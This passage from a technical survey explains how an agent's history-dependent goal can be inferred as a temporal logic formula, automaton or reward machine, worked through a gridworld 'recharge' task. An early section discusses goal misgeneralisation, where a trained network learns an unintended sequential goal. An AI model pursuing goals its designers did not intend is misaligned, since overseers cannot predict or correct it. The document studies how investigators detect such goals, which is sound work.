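# Inferring temporal logic specifications and reward machines from an agent's behaviour

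## Goals that depend on history, and how to write them down

Specification inference works out an agent's goal from a record of its behaviour when the goal may concern the order of events. The inferred goal is written as a formula in temporal logic, a finite automaton, or a reward machine, which is an automaton that outputs numeric rewards. The field grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which also infers a reward from behaviour but usually assumes that the reward depends only on the present situation. In robotics, specification inference lets a person show a machine a task instead of programming it. The same methods apply to a neural network when nobody is certain what goal it has learned.

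### The recharge task

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) introduced a small example that later papers took up. An agent moves north, south, east or west on a grid of coloured tiles. It has to reach a yellow tile, where it recharges, and must never touch red tiles, which are lava. If it steps on a blue tile, which is water, it has to dry off on a brown tile before it goes to yellow.

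A white square, X, has a yellow tile directly to its east and a brown tile two steps to its west. An agent that has just crossed water arrives at X. It should walk west to the brown tile, come back through X, and only then step east. It therefore stands on X twice in one episode, and the right move is west the first time and east the second.

No reward on squares and moves alone explains this. Under such a reward, the value of stepping east from X (the reward the agent can expect from then on if it acts well) is the same on both visits, because nothing that determines it has changed. If east is strictly better than west on the second visit, it was strictly better on the first. A reward that makes the two moves equally good, such as zero everywhere, does permit the observed behaviour. It permits the opposite behaviour too, and gives no reason why the agent's choice should follow its wetness.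 (With a fixed number of steps per episode, the best move can also depend on the steps left, but still not on the water.)

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) recovers the drying rule from a detour of this kind. On its 8-by-8 grid, wind pushes the agent down with probability 1/32 at each move. The agent tries to go left, slips into the water, and visits a brown tile before heading for the yellow charger, although a direct path was open. The detour would be odd if the agent only wanted to reach yellow and avoid red, but it is expected once the drying rule is added.

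The argument works only if the square is the agent's whole situation. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that presses a button, after which a cookie appears at random in one of two rooms. The agent sees only the room it is in. Its reward is simply 1 for eating the cookie, but it has to remember what it has already seen, so it may act differently on different visits to the same hallway. It needs that memory because part of the environment is hidden, not because its goal depends on history. In the recharge task the agent sees the whole state, so hidden information can't explain such a difference in behaviour.

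Goals that depend on history are particularly relevant to an investigator of a trained network. Training adjusts a network until its behaviour earns reward in the training environments, but does not copy the reward into the network. If two goals call for the same actions in every training environment, reward alone does not distinguish them, and the network may learn the one its designers did not intend. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The unintended goal can be a sequence. Suppose that in every training layout a strip of water separates the start from the brown and yellow tiles. Every agent then gets wet on the way, so "if wet, dry off before recharging" and "cross the strip, step on brown, then on yellow" prescribe the same moves. In a layout where the strip is dry, an agent with the second goal still walks to a brown tile, although it has no need to dry off. Nobody could have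 predicted this from the training reward, and an investigator who considers only rewards on squares cannot express the hypothesis that the agent has the second goal.

### Decision processes, traces and labels

A decision process without a reward is a tuple $(S, s_0, A, T)$ of a finite set of states, a starting state, a finite set of actions, and a function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of moving to $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. On the 8-by-8 grid, the states are the 64 squares and the actions are the four moves. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A history-dependent policy conditions on all the states and actions so far in the episode. A trace is the sequence of states and actions that an agent produces in one episode.

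A reward is Markov if it depends only on the latest transition, $(s,a,s')$. Otherwise it is history-dependent, which most papers call "non-Markovian". Adding memory variables to the state, known as state augmentation, can always make a history-dependent reward Markov. The crude way is to store the entire history, but the number of possible histories grows quickly. Ten moves on the grid allow $4^{10}$, or about a million, action sequences. For the recharge task, the state only needs to record whether the agent is wet before the episode ends.

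A hypothesis about a goal seldom needs coordinates. It uses atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about a state, here *red*, *yellow*, *blue* and *brown*. A labelling function $L$ maps each state to the set of propositions true there, so $L(X)$ is empty and a water tile has the label {*blue*}. Applying $L$ to each state in a trace gives a sequence of labels $\sigma_0, \sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$, which is also called a trace. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) instead labels the whole transition $(s,a,s')$, so a proposition can describe an action as well as a place.

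A specification is a set of acceptable traces. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues treat it as a reward that is 1 for a trace $\xi$ inside the set $\varphi$ and 0 for any other:

$$\varphi(\xi) = 1 \text{ if } \xi \in \varphi, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

One advantage of specifications is that they are easy to combine. The recharge task is the intersection of "reach yellow and avoid red" with "dry off before recharging if wet". The reward for an intersection is the smaller of the two rewards, so an agent can earn 1 only if it satisfies both. Adding two numeric rewards doesn't guarantee this, because the resulting behaviour depends on their relative scales and on the discount factor, the number $\gamma$ below 1 that multiplies a reward for each step of delay.

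The 2017 paper also gives an example of a numeric reward that fails when the map changes. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues removed the water and drying tiles and used a standard method to infer a Markov reward from demonstrations. With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent optimising that reward went round the lava and recharged. When they deleted one charging tile and changed nothing else, the route with the highest discounted reward ran through the lava. A specification that excludes every trace containing red does not involve this trade-off. This single example on a toy grid shows that the failure can happen, but not how common it is.

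### The task as a temporal logic formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 for traces that never end. Episodes end, so the natural version here is the one for finite traces, which De Giacomo and Vardi set out in 2013. Each formula is true or false at every position $i$ of the trace.

| Operator | Holds at position $i$ when |
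|---|---|
| $X\varphi$, "next" | there is a position $i+1$, and $\varphi$ holds there |
| $F\varphi$, "eventually" | $\varphi$ holds at $i$ or at some later position |
| $G\varphi$, "always" | $\varphi$ holds at $i$ and at every later position |
| $\varphi\,U\,\psi$, "until" | $\psi$ holds at some $j \ge i$, and $\varphi$ holds from $i$ up to, but not including, $j$ |
| $Y\varphi$, "yesterday" | there is a position $i-1$, and $\varphi$ holds there |
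| $O\varphi$, "once" | $\varphi$ holds at $i$ or at some earlier position |
| $H\varphi$, "historically" | $\varphi$ holds at $i$ and at every earlier position |
| $\varphi\,S\,\psi$, "since" | $\psi$ holds at some $j \le i$, and $\varphi$ holds at every position after $j$, up to and including $i$ |

The first row requires that a next position exist. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) singles out this difference between the finite and infinite versions as subtle but consequential. At the last position of a finite trace, $X\varphi$ is false for every $\varphi$, so "not next $\varphi$" is true there while "next not $\varphi$" is false. The two are equivalent on an infinite trace.

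A formula that uses only past operators takes its truth value from the last position, looking back over the finished trace. In that style the recharge task is

$$H\,\neg red \;\wedge\; O\,yellow \;\wedge\; H\big((yellow \wedge O\,blue) \rightarrow (\neg blue\; S\; brown)\big).$$

The agent has never been on red and has been on yellow at least once. The last clause requires that whenever the agent is on yellow, if it has ever been on blue, it has been on brown since its last visit to blue. The trace blue, brown, yellow passes, but brown, blue, yellow fails because the agent gets wet after drying off and is still wet when it reaches yellow.

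The condition "$O\,blue$" is necessary because "$\varphi$ since $\psi$" requires $\psi$ to have held at some position, as *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) points out. Without the condition, an agent that walked straight to the charger and never met any water would fail the task for not having dried off.

The same task has a formula that looks forward from the first position:

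$$G\,\neg red \;\wedge\; F\,yellow \;\wedge\; G\big(blue \rightarrow ((\neg yellow\; U\; brown) \vee G\,\neg yellow)\big).$$

Past-only and future-only formulas on finite traces can define exactly the same sets of traces, according to *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024), but future-only formulas can take more computation to process. In the worst case, a future formula translates into an automaton whose size is doubly exponential in the formula's length, while the automaton for a past formula is only singly exponential, according to *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025).

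### The task as an automaton and as a reward machine

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) reads labels one at a time. It has finitely many nodes (textbooks call them states), a starting node, a rule that gives the next node for each node and label, and a set of accepting nodes. It accepts a trace if the last label leaves it in an accepting node. Every LTL formula on finite traces has a DFA that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it, a result that *Mimicking Behaviors in Separated Domains* (2022) attributes to De Giacomo and Vardi. For recharge episodes that stop at the first yellow or red tile, four nodes are enough:

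| Node | no colour | blue | brown | yellow | red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (start) | Dry | Wet | Dry | Done | Failed |
| Wet | Wet | Wet | Dry | Failed | Failed |
| Done (accepting) | Done | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

On the labels blue, none, brown, none, yellow, the DFA goes from Dry to Wet, stays there, returns to Dry, stays again, and ends in Done. If the agent keeps moving after it has recharged, the formula still applies, so a later step onto lava or a second recharge while wet would violate it. The DFA then needs a fifth node for "has recharged and is wet again", and a red label must take it from Done to Failed.

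A reward machine has the same nodes and transitions but pays a number on each transition where the DFA gives a verdict at the end. In the notation of Toro Icarte and colleagues, it has a set of nodes $U$, a starting node $u_0$, a set of terminal nodes $F$, a function $\delta_u(u,\sigma)$ for the next node and a function $\delta_r(u,\sigma)$ for the reward. They call this the simple form. In their general form each node supplies an entire reward function over $(s,a,s')$, and they show that the simple form is a special case of it. Here is the recharge task, with the next node and then the payment in each cell:

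| Node | no colour | blue | brown | yellow | red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (start) | Dry, 0 | Wet, 0 | Dry, 0 | Over, 1 | Over, 0 |
| Wet | Wet, 0 | Wet, 0 | Dry, 0 | Over, 0 | Over, 0 |

Done and Failed have merged into one terminal node, Over, because the reward on the transition into it already shows which of the two occurred. That leaves three nodes, the same number as in the reward machine that *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) uses for its version of the task.

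### The product process

The payments above are history-dependent as far as the grid is concerned: the step from X onto yellow earns 1 on some occasions and 0 on others. They stop being history-dependent once the machine's node counts as part of the state. The product process has as its states the pairs $(s,u)$ of a square and a node, starts in $(s_0,u_0)$, and keeps the same actions. Its transition probabilities and rewards are

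$$T'((s,u),a,(s',u')) = \begin{cases} T(s,a,s') & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

$$R'((s,u),a,(s',u')) = \delta_r(u, L(s')).$$

The environment moves the agent to $s'$, and the machine reads the label of $s'$ and outputs a reward. This reward depends only on $u$, from the current pair, and $s'$, from the next pair, so it is Markov on pairs.

On the grid this gives at most 64 × 3 = 192 pairs. Square X is now split into two live states, (X, Dry) and (X, Wet), so ordinary calculation handles the detour correctly. We leave out the wind and use a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward of 1 on the $k$-th step from now is worth $0.9^{k-1}$.

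| State | value of east | value of west |
|---|---|---|
| (X, Dry) | 1 | $0.9^2 = 0.81$ |
| (X, Wet) | 0 | $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$ |

From (X, Dry), a step west wastes two moves. From (X, Wet), a step east ends the episode without reward, while going to the brown tile and back earns the reward on the fifth step. The discount also adds a preference for speed that is not in the specification alone.

Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy earns the same expected discounted reward in the product as in the original process with the machine attached. An optimal policy needs to know only the current pair of square and machine state, which on the original squares amounts to a finite memory, according to *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023). An optimal recharge agent therefore needs only one bit of memory, wet or dry. This all assumes that the machine tracks the right events; otherwise,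 the reward still depends on history after the pairing.

Papers differ on which square's label the machine reads, which can cause errors when code from two papers is combined. Topper and colleagues use the label of the square the agent enters, as above, while *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* uses the label of the square it leaves. Under the first convention, the machine never reads the label of the starting square, so an agent that starts in the water counts as dry unless the starting node is set to Wet.

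### What each language can express

On finite traces, LTL expresses the least. Its formulas define the same sets of traces as star-free regular expressions, which are built from single labels by union, concatenation and complement, without the star that means "repeat any number of times". A formula can count up to a fixed number, so LTL can express "at least two visits to blue", as $F(blue \wedge X F\,blue)$, but not "an even number of visits to blue". For every star-free set there is some number $n$ such that, once a block of labels has occurred $n$ times in a row, one more repetition never changes whether the trace belongs to the set. No such $n$ exists for the set of traces with an even number of visits to blue, because each additional blue changes whether the trace belongs.

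A DFA tracks the parity of blue labels with two nodes, Even and Odd, and switches between them on each blue label. *The Transformation Logics* (2023) instead extends LTL with new operators, such as one for parity, to express sets of traces that are not star-free. If episodes have a maximum length, LTL can express everything a DFA can, because any finite set of traces has a formula, but that formula may be larger because it may have to list every permitted count.

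DFAs cannot count without limit. To express "as many visits to brown as to blue", a DFA would need a new node for each possible difference between the two counts. Reward machines have the same limitation. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the reward can depend on the history only through which of finitely many regular expressions describes it. Even a reward machine with a single node, however, can express any Markov reward.

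A reward machine can specify how large a reward is, which a DFA cannot. In one of the gridworlds of Topper and colleagues, an agent gets a reward of 1 for bringing weak coffee to the office and 2 for strong coffee. A DFA can accept both deliveries or only the strong one, but it can't represent one as worth half the other. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reply that yes-or-no goals can express more than they seem to. "Run as fast as possible" is not a yes-or-no goal, but if a runner risks losing at every step, the goal "win the race" produces the same running. This reply works for someone designing a task, but an investigator has to accept the environment as it is, and it may contain no such risk.

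This ordering does not hold for traces that never end. On such traces, LTL can require an agent to keep returning to the charger forever. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that a reward machine cannot express specifications over infinite sequences. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the policy rankings each can produce, and finds that LTL and reward machines can each produce rankings that the other cannot. LTL gives every trace either 0 or 1, so it cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment.

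Reward machines are limited because their discounted value changes smoothly as the policy changes, whereas the value of an LTL formula can jump. For example, an agent next to a yellow charger might step onto it with probability $\varepsilon$ at each moment and otherwise wait. The probability that "eventually yellow" comes true is 1 for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, but 0 when $\varepsilon$ is zero. Under a reward machine with a reward of 1 for reaching yellow and a discount of 0.9, the policy's value is $\varepsilon/(1-0.9(1-\varepsilon))$, which is about 0.09 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and falls smoothly to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. Subramani and colleagues assume infinite traces and policies that ignore history, and they say that many but not all of their results carry over to policies with memory. For agents with memory in episodes that end, the finite-trace comparison is the more useful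 guide.

### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a decision process without a reward and a demonstration $D$, and looks for the reward $R$ that the demonstrator was pursuing. Many rewards produce the same optimal behaviour, so the data alone never single one out. The method also needs an assumption about how a reward turns into actions. Perfect optimality is too strict, because one slip by the agent would rule out its true goal. Topper and colleagues use Boltzmann rationality:

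$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q(s,a,R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q(s,a',R)}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a,R)$ is the expected discounted reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The agent chooses at random when $\alpha$ is zero, and its choices approach optimal ones as $\alpha$ grows.

For a history-dependent reward, each entry in the demonstration has to carry the sequence of labels $\lambda_i$ seen so far along with the state $s_i$ and the action $a_i$. The candidate reward machine runs over $\lambda_i$ and arrives at a node, and $Q$ comes from the product process. The probability of the demonstration is then

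$$P(D \mid R) \propto \prod_i \frac{e^{\alpha Q(s_i,\lambda_i,a_i,R)}}{\sum_{a} e^{\alpha Q(s_i,\lambda_i,a,R)}}.$$

The product also includes the environment's transition probabilities, but these are the same for every $R$, so they cancel in a comparison of two candidates. Multiplying the product by a prior $P(R)$ gives the posterior probability of $R$, up to a constant factor.

The wet agent at X illustrates the formula. This example counts only the moves east and west, and compares the true machine, shown in the table, with a one-node machine that gives a reward of 1 for yellow and ignores water. The agent goes west. With $\alpha = 5$, the true machine gives that move a probability of 0.96, from values of 0.656 for west and 0 for east. The one-node machine gives it 0.28, from values of 0.81 and 1. One step of the detour therefore favours the true machine by a factor of about 3.5. With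 $\alpha = 50$, the setting Topper and colleagues chose for their experiments, the factor is about 13,000. The strength of the evidence from a single odd move thus depends heavily on how reliable the investigator assumes the agent to be. The later step east from X, after drying off, doesn't help distinguish the machines because it has the same probability under both.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2021) use a close relative of the Boltzmann model above, the maximum causal entropy policy, in which $\ln \pi(a \mid \xi) = Q(\xi \cdot a) - V(\xi)$ for a history $\xi$. The value $V(\xi)$ of an unfinished history is $\ln \sum_a e^{Q(\xi \cdot a)}$, whereas the Boltzmann model would use the value of the best action. A history's value therefore increases with the number of ways to complete the task that remain open from it, as well as with how good the best of them is.

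## Choosing the events and the memory a hypothesis may use

Before using the likelihoods above to compare candidate goals, an investigator has to decide which events a candidate can depend on and what information about past events it can use. The simplest approach is to augment the state by hand, which means picking a few memory variables and then running ordinary IRL on the enlarged state. For the recharge task, the obvious variable is a bit, *wet*, that turns on at a blue tile and off at a brown one. The 64 squares become 128 states, and a standard algorithm needs no other change.

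The choice of events comes first, because memory can only record what the labels show. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives an example in which an agent steps left onto a coffee machine, steps back, and moves down twice to an office. The labelling function turns these five squares into the sequence none, coffee, none, none, office. A hypothesis based on this sequence can refer to coffee and offices, but not to the route between them. Krug and Neider (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* that a reward machine in the simple form cannot reward an agent for reaching a particular square unless the labelling function has an event for that square. In the recharge task, an investigator who labels only yellow and red tiles will never find the drying rule, however much memory the hypotheses have.

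Labels can also be wrong, and memory makes the errors last. If a sensor misses a blue tile, the *wet* bit stays off until the agent next touches water, so a single error can affect later decisions. Toro Icarte and colleagues listed noisy detectors as an open problem in 2019. Later methods tolerate some noise but still assume that a labelling function exists, according to *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026).

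### When the memory is sufficient

Let $m(h)$ be the value of the memory variables after a history $h$. State augmentation works if, whenever two histories $h$ and $h'$ end in the same environment state and $m(h) = m(h')$, every continuation earns the same rewards after $h$ as after $h'$. A continuation is any further sequence of actions and states that the environment allows. When the condition holds, the next reward depends only on the current state, memory value, action and next state, so it is Markov in the enlarged process. The investigator also needs a rule that computes the next memory value from the current one and the latest transition.

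The *wet* bit satisfies the condition. After any history that ends at X with a wet agent, an immediate step east earns 0, and a trip to the brown tile and back to yellow earns 1. The agent's actions before it last got wet make no difference.

The same condition determines the smallest sufficient memory. Call two histories with the same final state equivalent if every continuation earns the same rewards after both. The memory must take different values for two such histories if they are not equivalent. The smallest such memory therefore has as many values as there are classes of equivalent histories at the state with the most classes. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, is a similar result for automata that uses sequences of labels instead of histories of states. A set of sequences has a DFA exactly when the number of classes is finite, and the smallest such DFA has one node for each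 class.

In recharge episodes that stop at the first yellow or red tile, histories that end at X fall into two classes, dry and wet, and the continuation "step east" separates them. Histories that end on a water tile form a single class, because the agent is always wet there. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count two bits for the drying rule because their traces have a fixed length and continue after the agent recharges. One bit records whether the agent is wet, and the other records whether it has ever recharged while wet. The two bits have four possible values, but the rule has only three classes, because once the agent has broken the rule it stays broken, whether the agent is wet or dry.

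This test compares rewards, so an investigator who sees only behaviour cannot apply it directly. Shehab and colleagues, who learn the labels and the machine jointly from a policy, compare actions instead. If the agent's action probabilities in the same state differ after two histories, those histories must lead to different nodes. However, matching probabilities do not prove that two histories lead to the same node. For example, a wet agent and a dry one far from the charger may both walk west along the same corridor, although they belong to different classes.

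### A missing bit and a wrong one

Suppose that an investigator records 100 visits to square X. The agent is dry on 70 of them and wet on 30, and in each condition it takes the right action 98% of the time. (A Boltzmann agent would make fewer mistakes when more was at stake, but equal rates keep the arithmetic simple.) Without the *wet* bit, the investigator sees the agent go east with frequency

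$$0.7 \times 0.98 + 0.3 \times 0.02 = 0.692.$$

The best description without memory is an agent that goes east with probability 0.692 on every visit. Its cost per decision is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the action taken:

$$-0.692 \ln 0.692 - 0.308 \ln 0.308 \approx 0.617 \text{ nats.}$$

With the bit, the description gives probability 0.98 to the right action in each condition, and the cost falls to

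$$-0.98 \ln 0.98 - 0.02 \ln 0.02 \approx 0.098 \text{ nats.}$$

The gap is 0.519 nats per decision, or about 52 nats over the 100 visits, so the data are more than $10^{22}$ times as probable under the description with the bit as under the one without it. The gap per decision is the mutual information between the bit and the action, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

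That evidence is overwhelming, but it is visible only after someone has thought of the bit. A loss of 0.617 nats doesn't look wrong on its own, because plenty of agents are noisy. The one-node machine from the previous section, which rewards yellow and ignores water, assigns values of 1 and 0.81 to moving east and west from X. With $\alpha$ at about 4.3, the Boltzmann model then produces the same 69/31 split. An investigator who fitted $\alpha$ to the data would therefore mistake the effect of the missing bit for noise, and conclude that the agent wants to recharge but is careless about it.

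The investigator can catch this by checking whether the supposed noise depends on the past. If the agent were merely careless, its choices at X would not depend on how it got there. But when the investigator sorts the visits by whether the agent is wet, the agent goes east on 98% of visits in one group and 2% in the other. This check works only if the investigator sorts by the right event or by one correlated with it.

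The evidence also shrinks when the memory rarely matters. If only one visit in 100 is wet, the same calculation gives a gap of about 0.035 nats per decision, or 3.5 nats over 100 visits. A prior that favours small machines could easily outweigh that total.

A wrong guess can be harder to notice than an omission. Suppose that the investigator's bit means "has ever been wet", which is $O\,blue$ in the notation of the previous section. It turns on at the first blue tile and never turns off. It agrees with "is wet now" until the agent dries off and comes back. At X this happens in every wet episode, because the charger is to the east and the brown tile to the west. So 30 of the 70 dry visits are return visits after drying, and in the other 40 the agent has never touched water. (This ignores the few slips that end an episode early or send a dry agent west.)

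| Memory | What the investigator sees at X | Cost over 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 visits, 69% east | 61.7 nats |
| "Has ever been wet" | 40 visits, 98% east; 60 visits, 50% east | 45.5 nats |
| "Is wet now" | 70 visits, 98% east; 30 visits, 2% east | 9.8 nats |

The wrong bit fails the condition for success, even though it improves the fit by 16 nats, which an investigator could easily take as confirmation. The bit has the same value at X after the label histories "blue" and "blue, brown", but stepping east earns 0 after the first and 1 after the second. By the same argument that ruled out rewards on squares alone, no reward on squares and this bit can make west strictly better on the first visit and east strictly better on the second. This failure shows up as the 50% frequency in the second group.

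The symptom would not appear in a layout with a second charger beyond the brown tile, because an agent that had dried off would have no reason to return to X. As long as wet agents and agents that had dried off never visited the same square, the two bits would fit the record equally well. They would make different predictions only on a new map.

### The cost of remembering too much

Including every variable that might matter is cautious, but adding $k$ bits multiplies the number of states by $2^k$. On the 64-square grid, 10 bits give 65,536 states and 20 bits give about 67 million. Storing the entire history automatically satisfies the condition for success, but with four actions there are about $10^{12}$ action sequences of length 20. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use the established name for this growth, the "curse of history", and add that it affects goal inference particularly badly,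 because different hypotheses may depend on different parts of the history.

Unnecessary memory also wastes data. Three irrelevant bits split the 100 visits to X into eight groups of about 12. Fitting a separate probability of going east to each group will improve the fit by chance, by roughly half a nat for each extra group, or about 3.5 nats in total. The genuine *wet* bit improved the fit by the same amount when one visit in 100 was wet. A penalty on extra memory guards against such chance improvements, but it can also remove a genuine bit that is rarely used. The problem is worse with full histories, because most occur only once and the record has no second example to check a prediction against.

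Experiments on training agents suggest that a long history helps an agent less than the right few variables do. Krug and Neider trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, to visit one office, then another, and then return to the start. Its input was the last 100 states, which should have covered the steps it needed, but it still performed poorly. They add that a longer window makes training harder and that the necessary length isn't known in advance. Toro Icarte and colleagues also found that a network given the last 10 observations made little progress in three gridworlds where the agent sees only its current room. Three methods that used a recurrent network as memory did no better, although all of them received the labels as well.

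The agents in these experiments learned from rewards, whereas an investigator infers a goal from finished behaviour. The experiments are therefore evidence about how hard it is to extract the relevant memory from a long record, but they do not directly test goal inference.

### Finding memory by explaining the rewards

Several methods learn the events, the memory or both from data, but they differ in what the memory has to explain. In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos (2024) use the memory to explain the rewards, and they use no propositions. They start from a reward conflict, which is a pair of identical transitions $(s,a,s')$ with different rewards, such as the step from X onto yellow in the recharge task. Something earlier in the two episodes must account for the difference.

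Hyde and Santos look for the machine with integer linear programming, a method for finding whole-number values that satisfy linear constraints and minimise a linear function. 0-or-1 variables encode the machine's node before and after each step of each recorded episode. The constraints require every episode to start in the same node and each step to begin in the node where the last one ended. The same transition from the same node must always lead to the same next node and earn the same reward. The search begins with two nodes and adds another whenever the solver finds no solution. Among the machines with that number of nodes, the solver picks the one with the fewest hidden triggers, which are the transitions that change the node.

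In the recharge task, a trigger might be "moved south from this white square onto that blue one". This describes one particular move rather than entering water in general, so the investigator has to notice what the triggers have in common. The smallest solution may not involve water. If the agent happened to cross a certain white square only in its wet episodes, entering that square would resolve the conflict just as well. Hyde and Santos handle such coincidences by letting a learning agent act on each hypothesis and adding any episode that contradicts it to the data, which isn't possible with a fixed set of recordings.

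The agent learned to act optimally in all four office gridworld tasks used to test the method. The solver took less than a second in total on the task of delivering one item. It took about 4,200 seconds on delivering both coffee and mail, and about 12,000 seconds on visiting four rooms in order, although it used only 39 and 44 episodes respectively. In some runs of the coffee-and-mail task, the agent settled on one order of collection, and the learned machine left out the other order because it never occurred.

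Intermediate rewards made the solver much faster in another of their experiments. In one task an agent cooks, eats and leaves. The solver needed about 4 seconds when the agent earned a reward at each stage, and about 1,100 seconds when it received the same total only at the end. On a longer task that included washing up, the solver took 154 seconds with intermediate rewards and had found no stable solution after 100,000 seconds without them. A specification resembles the version with only a final reward, because it gives a single 1 or 0 to the whole trace. The method also assumes discrete states and rewards without noise. To save time, Hyde and Santos did not let the machine return to a node it had left. This restriction was harmless in their tasks, but in the recharge task it could require new nodes each time the agent got wet again after drying off.

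Krug and Neider also explain the rewards, but their machines describe events more generally. Each transition has a guard instead of a label. A guard is a formula about the raw state, such as $2 \le x < 3$. The user supplies either a list of possible guards or only a template. Krug and Neider use a box as the template, with a lower and an upper bound on each coordinate, and the solver finds the bounds. Learning starts with a one-node machine. Whenever the machine's reward differs from the real one, the algorithm stores the episode as a counterexample and looks for the smallest machine that fits all the counterexamples so far.

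On the discrete version of the two-office task, the learned machine gave the right reward on every trajectory that could occur. On a continuous version measuring 15 by 11 units, some edges of the boxes were off by up to 0.002 units, so the machine was wrong in a thin strip around an office. Krug and Neider prove that the method eventually finds an equivalent machine if every sequence of states keeps recurring and the templates can express the true guards. The second condition replaces the hand-made labelling function with a weaker assumption. One box can describe a rectangular pond, but two separate ponds need two guards. If the state contains only coordinates, the guards identify water only by its location on this map, so the machine would not work on a map with the pond elsewhere.

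Both methods have to observe the rewards, which seriously limits their use for goal inference. An investigator with access to the training environment can record the rewards, but a reward machine that fits them describes the goal the designers set. In the layouts where every agent has to cross a strip of water, either method could recover the drying rule from the rewards, even if the agent had learned the fixed sequence of tiles instead. The output still supplies candidate events and memory variables, which the investigator then has to test against what the agent does.

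### Finding memory without the rewards

Toro Icarte and colleagues compare three criteria for choosing a machine to serve as an agent's memory, using the task in which a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms. The first criterion is to take the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards. A single node that gives 1 for eating a cookie does this, but it does not help the agent find the cookie. The second is to take the machine whose best policy earns the most, which requires solving a learning problem for every candidate. The third, which they adopt, is to take a machine that records enough of the past to predict what comes next. They call a machine perfect if

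$$\Pr(o_{t+1}, r_t \mid o_0, a_0, \dots, o_t, a_t) = \Pr(o_{t+1}, r_t \mid o_t, x_t, a_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the observation, $a_t$ the action, $r_t$ the reward and $x_t$ the machine's node. For the cookie task, a perfect machine has four nodes: no cookie, a cookie in one of the two rooms, a cookie in the red room, and a cookie in the blue room.

Testing this equation directly would mean fitting a predictive model for each candidate, so Toro Icarte and colleagues use a substitute that takes less computation. For each node $u$ and label $l$, let $N_{u,l}$ be the set of labels that ever come next in the recordings. The search minimises the sum of $\ln |N_{u,l}|$ over all the recorded steps, so it favours machines that narrow down which labels can follow. It needs a labelling function but uses no rewards. After the search, the method estimates the machine's rewards by averaging the observed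 rewards for each node and label.

The substitute can miss memory that matters. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a world where a force pulls the agent down until it presses a button. The button changes how likely the agent is to move up, but not which labels can follow, so the search may not find a node for it. The *wet* bit has the same problem because being wet does not affect where the agent can move. In recordings of random movement, the same labels can follow whether the agent is wet or dry, so an extra node brings no gain. The substitute was designed for environments with hidden parts, and the recharge task has none. Toro Icarte and colleagues consider the first criterion sensible for fully observable environments, but it requires the rewards.

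An investigator could apply the same search to recordings of the agent whose goal is unknown. A wet agent that never makes mistakes does not step onto yellow before brown, so the *wet* node would now rule out yellow. But a single slip would put yellow back in the set, because the set ignores frequencies. With 30 wet visits to X and a 2% error rate, the chance of at least one slip is about 45%. The statistical models of the previous section avoid this problem because they treat a slip as improbable rather than impossible.

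In *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) infer a reward machine without needing rewards or a labelling function. Their data are camera images of a simulated robot arm that stacks blocks or puts them in set places. They assume that an expert spends more time at sub-goals than elsewhere. An image-recognition network converts each frame into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups similar frames. The frame nearest the centre of each group becomes its prototype. Each prototype defines one node and one proposition, which is true when the current frame is close enough to the prototype. The order in which the prototypes occur in the demonstrations determines the transitions. The method itself assigns a reward for reaching the goal node and adds intermediate rewards for progress towards it.

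The method inferred the correct machine in all five tasks, using one to six demonstrations for each. Placing three blocks took six demonstrations, one for each possible order. Robots trained on the inferred machines placed blocks about as accurately as robots trained on the true ones. But a scripted policy produced the demonstrations, and Baert and colleagues adjusted the clustering parameters and the closeness threshold for each task. Matching errors sometimes left a robot stuck in a node even after it had placed its block correctly.

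Each node in such a machine records only which prototype the agent matched last. This is enough for block tasks, because a picture of the table shows which blocks are already in place, but it could fail at square X in the recharge task. The agent passes through X twice in each wet episode and may cross water only briefly, so clustering by frequency could select X as a sub-goal and overlook the water. The machine would then enter the same node on both visits to X and lose any record of whether the agent was wet.

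## Scoring temporal logic formulas against demonstrations

Once the investigator has chosen the events, many formulas will fit the same demonstrations. For example, in ten recharge episodes an agent might always reach yellow, never touch red, and dry off whenever it is wet. The formula *true*, which accepts every trace, fits all ten. So do "never red", the full recharge task, and a formula that lists the ten recorded traces and rejects all others.

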